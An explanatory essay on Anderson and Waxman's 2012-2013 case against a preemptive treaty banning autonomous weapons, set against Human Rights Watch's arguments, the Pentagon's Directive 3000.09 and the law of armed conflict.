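# Anderson and Waxman's case against banning autonomous weapons

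## Autonomous weapons and the start of the dispute in 2012

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Since 2012 governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued over whether states should ban such weapons by treaty before they come into general use. Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University, and Matthew Waxman, a Columbia law professor who had held national security posts under President George W. Bush, were among the first to argue against a ban. In *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012) and *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), they proposed that states instead adapt the existing law of armed conflict, the international rules on conduct in war.

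### Human control and the weapons of 2012

The definition comes from Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the US Department of Defense issued on 21 November 2012. The directive was the first public policy on these weapons by any government. It defines selecting as deciding which target, or which specific group of targets, to attack. A drone that takes off, flies and lands by itself does not qualify as long as a person makes that decision. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and the US Navy has had a gun that meets it since 1980.

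Weapons are often classified by the human operator's role in the decision to attack. *Losing Humanity*, a report by the New York advocacy group Human Rights Watch (2012), used three terms for this role. A weapon with a human in the loop attacks only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop selects and attacks targets by itself, but an operator watches and can override it. A weapon with the human out of the loop needs no human input once someone has switched it on.

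The Predator and Reaper drones that the United States flew over Afghanistan had a human in the loop, meaning that a person, often on the other side of the world, made the final decision to fire. So did the SGR-1, a stationary sentry robot that South Korea installed for testing along its border with the North in 2010. Its heat and motion sensors could detect a person two miles away by day and one mile at night. It then alerted a command center, where soldiers decided whether to fire its machine gun or grenade launcher. But Human Rights Watch quoted an engineering journal as reporting that the robot also had an automatic mode, in which it could fire without a soldier's decision and so would no longer have a human in the loop.

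The navy's gun is the Phalanx, which defends ships against incoming missiles and aircraft. It finds, tracks and fires at them by itself, at 3,000 rounds a minute or more, while the crew watches. Anderson and Waxman put the Patriot, an American anti-missile system, in the same class because people activate it and can override it. They also listed Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets. But according to Human Rights Watch, Iron Dome only recommends a response and an operator has a moment at most to order the launch, which would barely put the human in the loop.

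Such supervision may not be an effective check. Human Rights Watch quoted the military analyst Peter W. Singer, who wrote that operators of the land-based version of the Phalanx had only a veto, with half a second to use it, and that few were willing to challenge the machine's judgment. Psychologists use the term automation bias for this tendency to trust an automated system even against the evidence.

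The Pentagon and Human Rights Watch defined autonomy differently. The Pentagon counted a weapon with a human on the loop as autonomous, which included the Phalanx. Human Rights Watch used "fully autonomous weapons" to mean those with the human out of the loop, or with so little supervision that the human was effectively out of it. In 2012, it said that no such weapon yet existed. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) classed defenses like the land-based Phalanx as automatic, because they run through a pre-programmed sequence in a structured setting, and left them outside the ban the group wanted, although its own account of the half-second veto might seem to make the land-based Phalanx fully autonomous. The two sides therefore did not disagree about whether navies may keep the Phalanx.

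### The rules a weapon has to meet

Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains most of the relevant law of armed conflict. Two of its rules concern the weapon itself, regardless of who uses it or where.

A weapon must not be indiscriminate by nature. Article 51(4)(b) forbids attacks with any means of combat "which cannot be directed at a specific military objective". A weapon fails this test if nobody can aim it, so that it is as likely to hit civilians as combatants. Article 35(2), which protects combatants, also forbids weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Anderson and Waxman gave the example of a warhead filled with glass, which makes treatment needlessly harder because X-rays cannot detect it in the wounded.

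A weapon that passes both tests is still subject to three more each time someone uses it:

- **Distinction.** Attackers must tell combatants from civilians, and military objects from civilian ones, and aim only at combatants and military objects.
- **Proportionality.** The civilian harm that an attacker expects must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage expected from the attack.
- **Precautions in attack.** Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and choose means and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum. They must warn civilians where circumstances permit. The attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

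Unlike the rules on the weapon itself, these rules depend on the circumstances of its use. Anderson and Waxman noted that a system too crude to tell fighters from residents in a city street might be lawful against a submarine, where there are few civilians or none. Proportionality is the hardest rule to apply, even for people. There is no accepted formula for weighing dead civilians against a captured bridge, and some military lawyers reason from one past case to the next. Anderson and Waxman mentioned precautions only in passing, although these include the duty to break off an attack, which bears directly on autonomous weapons. If no human is watching, the attack goes ahead unless the weapon detects that something has changed.

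Governments apply these rules to new weapons through weapons reviews. Under Article 36 of the Protocol, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This wording lets reviewers either reject a weapon altogether or approve it with conditions, for example that forces use it only at sea. Anderson and Waxman reported that Pentagon lawyers had turned down blinding laser weapons in the 1990s.

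In practice, states apply the duty unevenly. More than 170 have joined the Protocol, but Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites a 2019 count in which fewer than 20 were known to carry out reviews. Article 36 does not specify who conducts a review, and a single defense ministry official may be enough. The United States never joined the Protocol. Anderson and Waxman thought it "very likely" that Washington accepted the relevant provisions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. They turned out to be wrong about Article 36. Buchan reports that the United States has since stated that it does not regard the article as customary law and that it reviews weapons as a matter of policy. Israel, also outside the Protocol, praises reviews but does not call them an obligation. This is a weak basis for Anderson and Waxman's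 proposal, which relies heavily on weapons reviews, and it has not become much stronger since they wrote.

### "Losing Humanity", 19 November 2012

Specialists had argued about autonomous weapons for years, but the public began to notice only over a few days in November 2012. On 19 November, Human Rights Watch and the human rights clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before any army had them.

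The report relied on a forecast by some military and robotics experts that fully autonomous weapons would arrive within 20 to 30 years. Human Rights Watch also found plans for greater autonomy in the armed forces' own papers. A Pentagon roadmap referred to "gradually reducing the degree of human control", and the US Air Force expected people to move from being in the loop to being on the loop. In many of these papers, the armed forces also promised that humans would keep control of lethal force for the foreseeable future. Human Rights Watch welcomed the promises but pointed out that policy could still change as the technology improved.

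The report argued that such weapons could never comply with the legal requirements of distinction and proportionality, because both call for human judgment. To tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, a soldier has to understand what the other person intends, which the report said a robot could not do. It added that the weapons would probably violate the Martens Clause, an old provision of the law of armed conflict that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience".

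Other objections were separate from the legal tests. A robot feels no compassion, so a dictator could use it against his own people without fear that it would refuse. Leaders who risk no soldiers of their own may go to war more readily. And if a robot killed unlawfully, it would be hard, and arguably unfair, to punish the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer. Punishing the robot would be meaningless. This last objection is known as the accountability gap.

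These are claims of different kinds. The claim that machines can never read intentions is a prediction about technology, and better technology could refute it. The worry about dictators would only get worse if the machines improved. The report used both to support one demand, which gave critics an obvious weakness to attack. It also asked states to begin weapons reviews at the very start of development, which nobody on the other side opposed.

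### The Pentagon's directive, 21 November 2012

Two days later Ashton Carter, the deputy secretary of defense, signed Directive 3000.09, which was not written in reply. The department had set up a group to work on the policy in the spring of 2011, according to *US killer robot policy*, an article by the arms control advocate Mark Gubrud for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC).

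The directive sorts weapons by type and by use. For some combinations the department's ordinary procedures for approving weapons were enough.

| Type of weapon | Uses that needed only ordinary approval |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous: attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected | Lethal or non-lethal force against any target, people included. If an unmanned system lost its communications link, it must not choose new targets by itself |
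| Human-supervised autonomous: selects and attacks by itself, but an operator can step in and stop it | Local defense of manned bases and of manned ships, aircraft or vehicles against sudden or massed attack. It must not select humans as targets |
| Any autonomous weapon, supervised or not | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic jamming, against equipment |

Three people had to approve any use outside the table, once before formal development began and again before forces received the weapon: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The requirement covered any autonomous weapon meant to pick out and kill people. It also covered a drone that finds and bombs tanks on its own, because a bomb is kinetic force. A gun like the Phalanx needed approval if it was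 on a ship with no crew, because the exception was for manned platforms.

Before signing, the three officials had to ensure several things, including realistic testing against an adversary who adapts, a design that breaks off an attack or asks for human input when the weapon cannot finish in the intended time, and a legal review. For an "urgent military operational need", they could ask the deputy secretary to waive every requirement except the legal review. The directive did not apply to cyber operations or mines.

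Many readers took the directive for a ban, or something close to one. Reason made this mistake in its headline, *Pentagon Says Armed Drones Will Always Be Under Human Control*. *New US policy*, on the website of the later campaign Stop Killer Robots, said the directive required a human always to be "in-the-loop" for lethal force. Human Rights Watch called it "in effect a moratorium", but it also set out the waivers in detail and noted that the policy would lapse within ten years and did not bind the CIA.

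The Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapon systems does not require a human in the loop. Its general rule is that weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department did not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch asked whether one operator overseeing a dozen weapons would be enough. A Pentagon spokesman told Gubrud that the policy was "not a moratorium on anything" and that the ten-year expiry was routine for directives. *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Gubrud 2012), published a few days after the directive came out, summarized the policy more accurately than most accounts did. It described the policy as letting machines target machines and men target men, and added that the department had not ruled out autonomous weapons that kill people.

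Gubrud later found a weaker point in the directive's distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank targets and choose when to fire, provided that a human has selected the target. The directive does not specify what the human must do to select it. Gubrud wrote for ICRAC that turning such a weapon into an autonomous one would take at most "a trivial modification". The directive also counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, although some of them lock on to a target only after launch, when nobody is steering them. The operator is supposed to launch them so that the seeker will probably find only the intended target. Anderson and Waxman would base much of their case on unclear boundaries like these. The department revised the directive in 2023.

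### The campaign for a treaty

In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organizations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* describes it as an international coalition, coordinated by Human Rights Watch, that adopted *Losing Humanity*'s demand for a preemptive ban on development, production and use.

The new campaign was modeled on the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which Human Rights Watch had helped to found in 1992. That coalition had pressed sympathetic governments to conclude the Ottawa Convention of 1997, a ban on antipersonnel mines, without waiting for the United States, Russia or China. The new campaign's organizers had reason to think the method could work again. But the harm they warned of was harder to picture, because by the campaigners' own account no fully autonomous weapon had yet harmed anyone, whereas landmines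 had been killing and maiming people for decades and survivors could testify to their effects.

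## Anderson and Waxman's argument against a treaty, 2012 to 2013

In April 2012, seven months before Human Rights Watch called for a ban, Anderson and Waxman circulated a draft of *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012). Smaller groups such as ICRAC were already campaigning for a treaty, and the draft argued against one. A week after Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, Anderson and Waxman responded on Lawfare, a blog about national security law, with *Human Rights Watch Report on Killer Robots, and Our Critique* (2012). Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch replied, and the exchange continued into January 2013. Anderson and Waxman then expanded their essay for the Hoover Institution.

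### Automation in small steps

Anderson and Waxman's premise was that human control over weapons would shrink gradually, with no clear point at which a weapon becomes autonomous. Better sensors and computers would make each step possible, while faster combat and political pressure to protect soldiers and civilians would make it attractive. They gave the example of an unmanned fighter jet, which might turn more sharply than a pilot's body can stand. If the jet maneuvers too fast for a person to control, its weapons may have to fire just as fast. Fighters also attack targets on the ground, so the automation could spread to those attacks.

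Anderson and Waxman's fullest example was a small armed robot that scouts ahead of peacekeepers in a city where snipers may be hiding. In the first version, the robot looks for signs of certain enemy weapons and alerts a soldier, who decides whether to shoot. In the next, the robot shoots unless the soldier vetoes it. In 2013 they added a further version, which fires by itself but requests permission when the expected civilian harm exceeds a set level. At that stage, the person in charge may be far from the battlefield, and an enemy can jam or hack the radio link. One remedy is to let the robot act alone, without the link.

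Each change in this story solves a practical problem, so nobody has to want an autonomous weapon for one to result. That is plausible, but some steps are bigger than others. The second version no longer needs the soldier's approval, and anyone who read the robot's specifications would notice that. It is much harder to tell whether a soldier who has only a veto gets enough time and information to use it.

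The premise is also persuasive partly because it draws on a second meaning of autonomy. Anderson and Waxman adopted the Pentagon's definition, under which autonomy depends on who selects the target. But they also wrote of "genuine" autonomy, meaning that a machine can adapt to unpredictable surroundings instead of following fixed steps. Adaptability does come in degrees, but it does not follow that the choice of target also passes from human to machine by degrees.

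### Where a treaty would draw the line

Anderson and Waxman concluded that even states that favored a ban could not agree on what it prohibited. Malinowski disagreed in a reply that Anderson and Waxman posted as *Tom Malinowski Responds on Autonomous Lethal Systems* (Anderson and Waxman 2012). He accepted that automation would probably advance in small steps, but he was sure that armed forces could tell a human's decision to kill from a machine's.

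Malinowski then narrowed the ban. In *Tom Malinowski Responds on Lethal Autonomous Systems* (Wittes 2012), he argued with Lawfare's editor, Benjamin Wittes, and exempted systems that fire on unmanned objects such as incoming missiles. In January, in *Tom Malinowski Ups the Game in Lawfare's Discussion of Killer Robots* (Wittes 2013), he said that lethal force should never be used without a human in the loop. He wrongly believed that the Pentagon had just adopted this rule.

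Malinowski's line is easier to apply than the one in *Losing Humanity*, which depended on how effective the human supervision was. Human Rights Watch had admitted that where to draw that line needed further study. Anderson and Waxman saw the same difficulty, writing that whether a weapon was autonomous might depend less on its design than on what its operators could do in practice. An inspector would then have to judge the crew's training and workload as well as the machine.

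Even the simpler line was hard to apply. Wittes imagined a small, quiet robot sent to kill a terrorist leader who keeps his family close. A human has chosen the target, but the robot decides when to strike, waiting until the family is outside its tiny blast radius. Malinowski granted that such a strike might be lawful but objected to letting a machine weigh the lives of bystanders. Under the Pentagon's directive, however, the robot would be only semi-autonomous, because a human had selected the target. So the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch would probably have classified this weapon differently, which supports Anderson and Waxman's prediction about definitions.

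Human Rights Watch argued instead, in *Making the Case* (2016), that negotiators usually settle definitions last. The first draft of the landmine treaty borrowed its definition from an older agreement, and delegates were still arguing over it at the final conference. States began the talks on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, by promising to prohibit those that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", and worked out afterwards which ones did. Human Rights Watch added that most states with a public position already agreed on the basic points that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist and that they would select and attack targets without human control.

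This shows that talks can start without a definition, but they may still end without one. Negotiators on mines and cluster munitions could argue over particular weapons that armies already stockpiled. The agreement that Human Rights Watch described was also weaker than it looked, since under the Pentagon's definition autonomous weapons had existed since 1980.

### Who would join, and who would cheat

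Anderson and Waxman argued that the states most likely to build autonomous weapons were also the least likely to give them up. They expected a treaty to win "wide superficial acceptance" among other states but have little effect. They wrote that some American allies even wanted Washington to press ahead. The 2012 essay specified Asian allies worried about China, but the 2013 version didn't mention China in this passage.

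They made the same objection in 2013, when Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, proposed that states adopt national moratoria. In Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* they predicted that a moratorium would attract the countries with the least invested in the technology. They also opposed giving the UN's human rights officials the leading role, and thought the states developing the weapons would pay more attention to the existing law of armed conflict.

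Human Rights Watch replied in *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) that opponents had also called the landmine and cluster munition treaties impossible. The number of countries that joined those treaties does not answer Anderson and Waxman's objection, which concerned the major military powers. Human Rights Watch's argument about stigma was better. It said that a ban would create a clear and widely recognized standard, and that many states outside the treaty would follow it to avoid the disgrace of using a condemned weapon.

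Anderson and Waxman praised the United States for publishing its own standards on landmines and cluster munitions, and held up those policies as a model for autonomous weapons. But in a footnote to the 2012 draft, they acknowledged that Washington had been responding to an initiative by campaigners and others abroad. The United States did not join the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions, but pressure from the campaigns still helped change its policy, although on terms it set itself.

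Members of any arms treaty are tempted to cheat while others comply, and Anderson and Waxman thought dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, would make this treaty harder to police. In 2012 they had written that the software that decides when to fire is not so different from the software a home-care robot uses to decide that its patient needs emergency help. They added that engineers would build the weapon's functions into the rest of the machine, so nobody could say which part was prohibited or at what stage of development.

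Human Rights Watch answered that a ban on development would cover only research that was useful exclusively for fully autonomous weapons or explicitly intended for them. Such a ban would allow work on self-driving cars, but it would also allow nearly all the work on the scout robot, because until the last step its makers could truthfully say they were building a supervised weapon. A narrower ban on development can do less to prevent a state from getting within a software update of the prohibited weapon.

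### Submarines, poison gas and lasers

Both sides appealed to history. Anderson and Waxman argued that when a new weapon gives one side a great advantage, others tend to adopt it, and legal prohibitions often erode as a result. Diplomats tried to ban submarines before and after the First World War. When that failed, the London Naval Treaty of 1930 required a submarine to bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it, but this proved impractical in the Second World War. Aircraft followed a similar course. The Hague conference of 1899 prohibited dropping projectiles from balloons, and rules for air warfare drafted in 1923 were never adopted. In both cases, the surviving law governed how the weapon was used.

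Anderson and Waxman accepted that some weapons bans work. They thought the ban on poison gas had worked well over the twentieth century, despite violations in the First World War and later by Italy in Ethiopia and by Iraq in the 1980s. They acknowledged that many people considered the landmine treaty a success, but called it "very much the exception".

Anderson and Waxman argued that the later treaties on chemical and biological weapons were poor models. Everyone already understood what those treaties were meant to prevent, they wrote in another footnote to the 2012 draft, and the difficult work was to control ingredients that industry also needs. A treaty on autonomous weapons would first have to define what it banned, and new technology would keep reopening the question. This is a good argument, because a chemist can identify a nerve agent whatever its owner intends, while South Korea's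 SGR-1 reportedly had a supervised and an automatic mode in the same machine.

Malinowski had a better precedent in the ban on blinding lasers. States agreed to it in 1995, before any army had deployed the weapons, although the underlying technology has many acceptable uses. The ban covers only laser weapons whose sole or partial purpose is to cause permanent blindness. So a technology's dual use does not by itself rule out a treaty. But the laser protocol forbids only use and transfer, while the campaign against autonomous weapons also wanted to forbid development and production, which are the hardest to ban when a technology is dual-use.

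Anderson and Waxman attribute the success of the ban on blinding lasers largely to military officers, who disliked the idea of blinding people. It is unclear whether officers feel the same way about autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch cited a 2013 online survey of Americans in which 73 percent of active-duty personnel opposed them, but the whole sample was only 1,000 people, so it probably included few service members. Officers would also lose much more by giving up a defense against attacks too fast for humans than by giving up blinding lasers.

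### Weapons that might spare civilians

Anderson and Waxman also argued that an effective ban could do harm. Autonomous weapons might one day cause fewer civilian deaths than the alternatives, and if a treaty prohibited research as well as use, later generations would never learn what benefits they had lost. People disagreed about whether machines could ever meet the legal tests, but this argument depended only on the possibility that they might.

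Malinowski replied that remote-controlled weapons already offer the same protection. A robot does not panic or tire, and it can approach a target closely without fear for its life and combine information from many sources. These advantages remain when a person makes the final decision, so he saw no reason to give up that extra check.

Wittes meant his robot as an answer, since no human could pick the right split second to strike. His other example was a Hellfire missile that would dive harmlessly into the ground if, after launch, it calculated a higher risk to civilians than its operators had accepted. The missile is the weaker example, because a treaty could easily let machines call off attacks while reserving the decision to launch them for people. Anderson and Waxman's jammed radio link is a more serious difficulty for Malinowski, because no one can control a robot remotely without a link.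 A commander could still keep the robot from firing whenever it lost contact, a stricter version of the Pentagon's rule for semi-autonomous drones. That would reduce military effectiveness and perhaps lead to the deaths of the peacekeepers the robot was protecting.

### A treaty that only regulates

Anderson and Waxman also doubted that states should negotiate a milder treaty that permitted autonomous weapons under certain conditions. The 2012 essay covered this only briefly, but in 2013 they described what such a treaty might contain, for example a provision allowing more automation in naval combat between machines, where there are few civilians. They argued that rules precise enough to guide engineers would soon be out of date, and that looser, more lasting rules might be empty. They thought it more prudent to let less formal processes go first, which left room for a later treaty.

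Anderson (2017) was still asking why there was any hurry. He pointed out that states showed little appetite for a treaty on cyber weapons, even though these were already in use and spreading rapidly, whereas autonomous weapons were "merely hypothetical". Malinowski had offered a reply in 2012, arguing that a ban becomes difficult or impossible once a weapon has entered the arsenals of major powers and an industry has grown up around it. Cyber weapons, as Anderson described them, seem to be an example of this.

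Malinowski disliked regulation for a different reason. He argued that nobody could write rules in advance for everything a robot might meet. For example, a machine that looks for enemy uniforms may find children wearing jackets taken from dead soldiers. Human Rights Watch feared that armies would stretch any permission they received. Defenders of cluster munitions used to say that forces could lawfully fire them at an isolated military target in a desert, but armies used them in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

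### Norms in place of a treaty

Anderson and Waxman did not want governments to wait and see. Once engineers have fixed a design and a government has spent heavily on it, they warned, a legal review tends to become an exercise in justification. Anderson and Waxman proposed that the United States build up norms in roughly this order:

1. Lawyers and engineers apply the law of armed conflict to each weapon from the research stage onward, and continue through design, testing and deployment.
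2. The government publishes its principles and explains how it vets weapons, including the standards it uses, even where it has to keep test results secret. Directive 3000.09 was a first example.
3. It shares test results with allies in NATO and Asia and works out common standards with them.
4. Governments, independent experts or both discuss how existing law applies. The model was the Tallinn Manual on cyber warfare, for which a NATO-affiliated center had commissioned a group of legal experts to propose interpretations that states could consider.
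5. Eventually, the American standards might become the basis for export controls, first on sales to allies and later on the international market.

Anderson and Waxman recognized that their argument had an obvious weakness, because defense officials prefer to say nothing. They answered that Washington would have to resist this instinct, because otherwise other countries would set the standard. Human Rights Watch thought this was unrealistic, and noted in 2016 that no state was known to have disclosed a review in which it rejected a weapon. Anderson and Waxman's own account of Pentagon lawyers rejecting blinding lasers fits this complaint, since they cited private interviews as their source.

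Under the proposal, the United States would also have demanded more of others than it would accept for itself. According to Lawfare's *A Policy Paper on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, it was to insist that all parties carry out the weapons reviews described in Article 36. The United States has since said that customary law does not require it to conduct these reviews.

Anderson and Waxman broadened their definition of "norms" between the two essays. In 2012 they defined norms as widely held expectations about proper conduct and expressly "not binding legal rules". In 2013 they included such expectations "whether formally binding or not". Their November 2012 reply to Human Rights Watch had already used the broader wording, although in December Anderson (2012), in *Readings*, still described the norms as not generally matters of international law. The 2013 essay also gave campaigners and the Red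 Cross a part in pressing states to be open about their reviews. Under the broader definition, the norms could one day become customary law or even a treaty, which brings the proposal closer to what supporters of regulation wanted. It also makes the proposal harder to prove wrong, because almost any agreement would count as a success.

### Whether rivals would follow

The hardest test for the proposal is a scenario from the essays in which someone, perhaps China or Russia, builds and sells a weapon that shoots at whoever is firing and cannot take account of nearby civilians. The United States would face an effective weapon that it considered illegal to use. Malinowski called this "the classic argument" for proposing a prohibition. A country that will not use a weapon loses little by banning it, and may gain if its enemies agree to the ban.

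Malinowski did not believe that voluntary restraint would have the same effect as a treaty. He thought Russian and Chinese generals were unlikely to discuss with NATO how to program the rule of distinction, and that other countries would not copy American limits that Washington could drop whenever it liked. He conceded that a treaty would not guarantee wide support or full compliance. But he thought that only the major industrial countries would be able to mass-produce such weapons for some time, and that even Russia and China generally respected binding rules on producing and exporting arms. Anderson and Waxman expected the technology to spread more widely, because unlawful autonomous weapons are much easier to build than lawful ones.

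Malinowski had repeated the warning about dictators and named Bashar al-Assad, so Anderson and Waxman answered him directly on Syria. They pointed out that the treaty against chemical weapons had not kept Assad from acquiring them, and that Washington was then threatening him with military action if he used them. They argued that only "a strong combination of power and principles" would stop him, but conceded that international law gave the United States a stronger basis for acting.

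The example supports their case less than they supposed. Syria had not joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2012, so its stockpile shows little about how a treaty affects its members. The threat also failed. In August 2013 a sarin attack, which Washington blamed on Assad's forces, killed hundreds of people near Damascus. If law helps to justify action against an offender, a clear prohibition would seem to help more than an unwritten expectation.

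Anderson and Waxman hoped that norms would make building or selling unlawful weapons more damaging politically and diplomatically. Human Rights Watch expected stigma to have the same effect. A government that is not deterred by the consequences of breaking a treaty has no evident reason to fear the lesser consequences of ignoring a norm, so on this point Anderson and Waxman's proposal is no stronger than a ban and probably weaker.

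Norms would also guide American engineers, reassure the officers who have to use the weapons and make it easier to fight alongside allies, whatever Russia or China did. The United States would already have its own autonomous weapons if a rival ignored the norms, whereas under a treaty it would have to start building them late if a rival broke the agreement. That is a serious reason for Washington to prefer norms, but a weaker one for countries that do not expect to own such weapons and mainly want protection from them.

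## The dispute over legality, morality and responsibility, 2013 to 2017

The plan to rely on existing law makes sense only if autonomous weapons can comply with it. Human Rights Watch had argued in *Losing Humanity* that they could not. In 2013 Anderson and Waxman replied that autonomy does not in itself make a weapon unlawful. They argued that a machine that picks its own targets is not inherently indiscriminate, as long as it has reliable enough information about them.

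Anderson and Waxman later wrote *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014) with Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department. They considered another rule, which forbids weapons whose effects nobody can control. The standard example is a biological weapon, because the attacker cannot control where a virus spreads. Software that learns may make choices its designers did not foresee, but the three argued that the rule concerns a weapon's effects, not its decisions.

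### Where an autonomous weapon might be lawful

If autonomy is not unlawful in itself, the legality of an autonomous weapon depends heavily on where forces use it. Suppose, in an invented example that neither side used, that a weapon detects 95 percent of the military objects around it and wrongly flags 5 percent of the civilian ones. In a town with 50 military and 950 civilian objects, it flags about 48 of each, so half of what it flags is civilian. At sea, among 50 military and 5 civilian objects, it again flags about 48 military objects but an average of only 0.25 civilian ones, about 0.5 percent of everything it flags. The law sets no permitted error rate, but a reviewer could reasonably approve this weapon for the open sea and reject it for the town.

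For the near future, Anderson and Waxman proposed that responsible states avoid the hardest judgments by programming a fixed rule. For example, the weapon must hold its fire, or ask an operator, if it identifies any person within a set radius of the target. Such a weapon would be clearly lawful because it would do much less than the law allows. In *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (2017), they gave a different version, in which the weapon does not fire if it detects any civilian. That rule is much harder to program because the weapon has to tell civilians from soldiers rather than just detect people, and a fixed rule should avoid that problem. But the original rule would also protect enemy soldiers, so it suits attacks on missiles, radars and unmanned craft and is of little use against infantry.

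Human Rights Watch did not deny that lawful uses were imaginable, but answered that armies rarely limit a weapon to such uses once they have stockpiled it, again citing cluster munitions. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of military law, had argued that the duty to take precautions would prevent this, because commanders may use an autonomous weapon only when no other available weapon would achieve the same result with less civilian harm. Human Rights Watch replied in 2014 that this assumes commanders obey the law, and that even forces that usually obey it might be tempted to break it in dire circumstances.

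If a navy lends the hypothetical weapon to troops fighting in the town, the civilian share of what it flags rises from 0.5 to 50 percent without any change to the software. But artillery is also lawful in a desert and potentially indiscriminate in a town, and the usual response is to restrict its use rather than ban it. The critics therefore needed reasons to object to autonomy itself, and Anderson and Waxman identified four.

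### Whether machines can apply the law

Many supporters of a ban believed that no machine would ever apply distinction and proportionality well enough. Anderson and colleagues cited the roboticist Noel Sharkey as one of them.

Anderson and Waxman described how engineers might try to program a weapon to follow the rules of distinction and proportionality. For distinction, they could start with a list of clear targets, such as a person shooting at the robot, and have the machine learn from examples to recognize others. For proportionality, they would have to assign values to targets and to categories of people, estimate the probable gain and harm, and set the point at which harm becomes excessive. They would also have to decide how confident the machine must be before it fires. Anderson and Waxman admitted that engineers were a long way from achieving this in places full of civilians, and objected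 only to the claim that it was impossible.

Human Rights Watch based its reply on the accepted test for proportionality, which is whether a reasonable military commander would have launched the attack. It quoted Anderson and Waxman's remark that proportionality is "partly an ethical issue of attaching weights to the variables at stake". It argued that programmers cannot decide in advance what would be reasonable in situations they cannot foresee. On distinction, it repeated that machines cannot read intentions, which may show only in tone of voice, facial expression or posture.

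The two sides also disagreed about when someone has to make the legal judgment. Anderson and colleagues expected human commanders to do much of the analysis before launch, considering the likely presence of civilians and the weapon's limits. Human Rights Watch objected that deciding to deploy a weapon is not the same as deciding to attack, because the commander can only predict what the weapon will encounter. The first argument works better for a ship's gun that a crew switches on as missiles approach, since little can change before it fires. The objection is stronger for a weapon that searches a district for hours, since it may find a situation that its commander never considered.

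Anderson and Waxman also thought machines might do better than soldiers because they feel no fear, panic or desire for revenge. Human Rights Watch granted that this had some merit but replied that soldiers also feel compassion and a strong reluctance to kill. Its 2014 paper cited S.L.A. Marshall, an American general who interviewed thousands of soldiers in the Second World War and claimed that usually only 15 to 20 percent fired at the enemy. Historians have long disputed his figure. Even if it were right, it would be about firing at enemy soldiers, and Human Rights Watch could only assume that soldiers were more reluctant to kill civilians.

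Anderson and Waxman rightly called this objection mostly empirical. Human Rights Watch came to phrase it more like a forecast. In 2016 it wrote that the weapons "would likely be unable to comply reliably" with the law, a weaker claim than the one in *Losing Humanity*. It also quoted a doubt that artificial intelligence, "which always seems just a few years away", would ever work well enough. Later progress has made this doubt look wrong about artificial intelligence in general, but it does not show that a machine can judge proportionality.

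The remaining disagreement was over the burden of proof. Anderson and Waxman saw no basis for banning a technology on the assumption that it would fail, while Human Rights Watch thought it unwise to develop one in the belief that it would work. Predicting whether the technology will work is not itself a moral question, but deciding how much risk to accept before anyone knows is a moral question.

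### Whether a machine should decide to kill

The moral objection is that only a person, with a conscience and the capacity for moral judgment, should make the decision to kill, even if the machines worked perfectly. Anderson and colleagues cited the philosopher Peter Asaro for this view, and in 2017 Anderson and Waxman credited the ethicist Wendell Wallach with its fullest version. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur who had proposed national moratoria, also held it. In a passage quoted by Human Rights Watch, he wrote that if autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable, "no other consideration can justify" deploying them, however well they perform.

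Human Rights Watch gave three reasons for this view. Machines lack the judgment to apply a general principle in its proper spirit to a particular case. They cannot understand the value of a life, so letting them take one offends human dignity. They are not moral agents, because they cannot be at fault for what they do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check a robot's attacks against programmed rules. Human Rights Watch doubted that anyone could build it, and added that following an algorithm would still not make a robot a moral agent.

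Anderson and Waxman replied with their own principle, that a weapon should be judged morally by whether it can consistently meet the requirements of the law of armed conflict, and that "the 'package' it comes in, machine or human" is secondary. They expected people who had come to trust driverless cars and robot surgeons to want the same safety in war, and perhaps to consider refusing it immoral. Anderson later called a ban a moral mistake for this reason.

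The comparison with cars leaves out the main point of the objection, which is that these weapons are meant to kill enemy soldiers. A driverless car that kills someone has failed at its task. Anderson and Waxman came closer to acknowledging this in 2017, when they conceded that there might be "something of genuine moral concern" in letting a machine decide to kill, because it diminishes the dignity of the person killed. They still thought dignity had to give way at some point if the machine clearly killed fewer people.

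No experiment could settle this disagreement, because Heyns's objection would stand even if a machine performed better than people. But the objection does not justify the broad ban its supporters wanted. It does not apply to a weapon that shoots down missiles, and it is weaker where people already do not deliberate. An artillery crew firing at a map coordinate miles away, for example, has little chance to deliberate about any particular life. Heyns himself complained that machines exclude a moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible".

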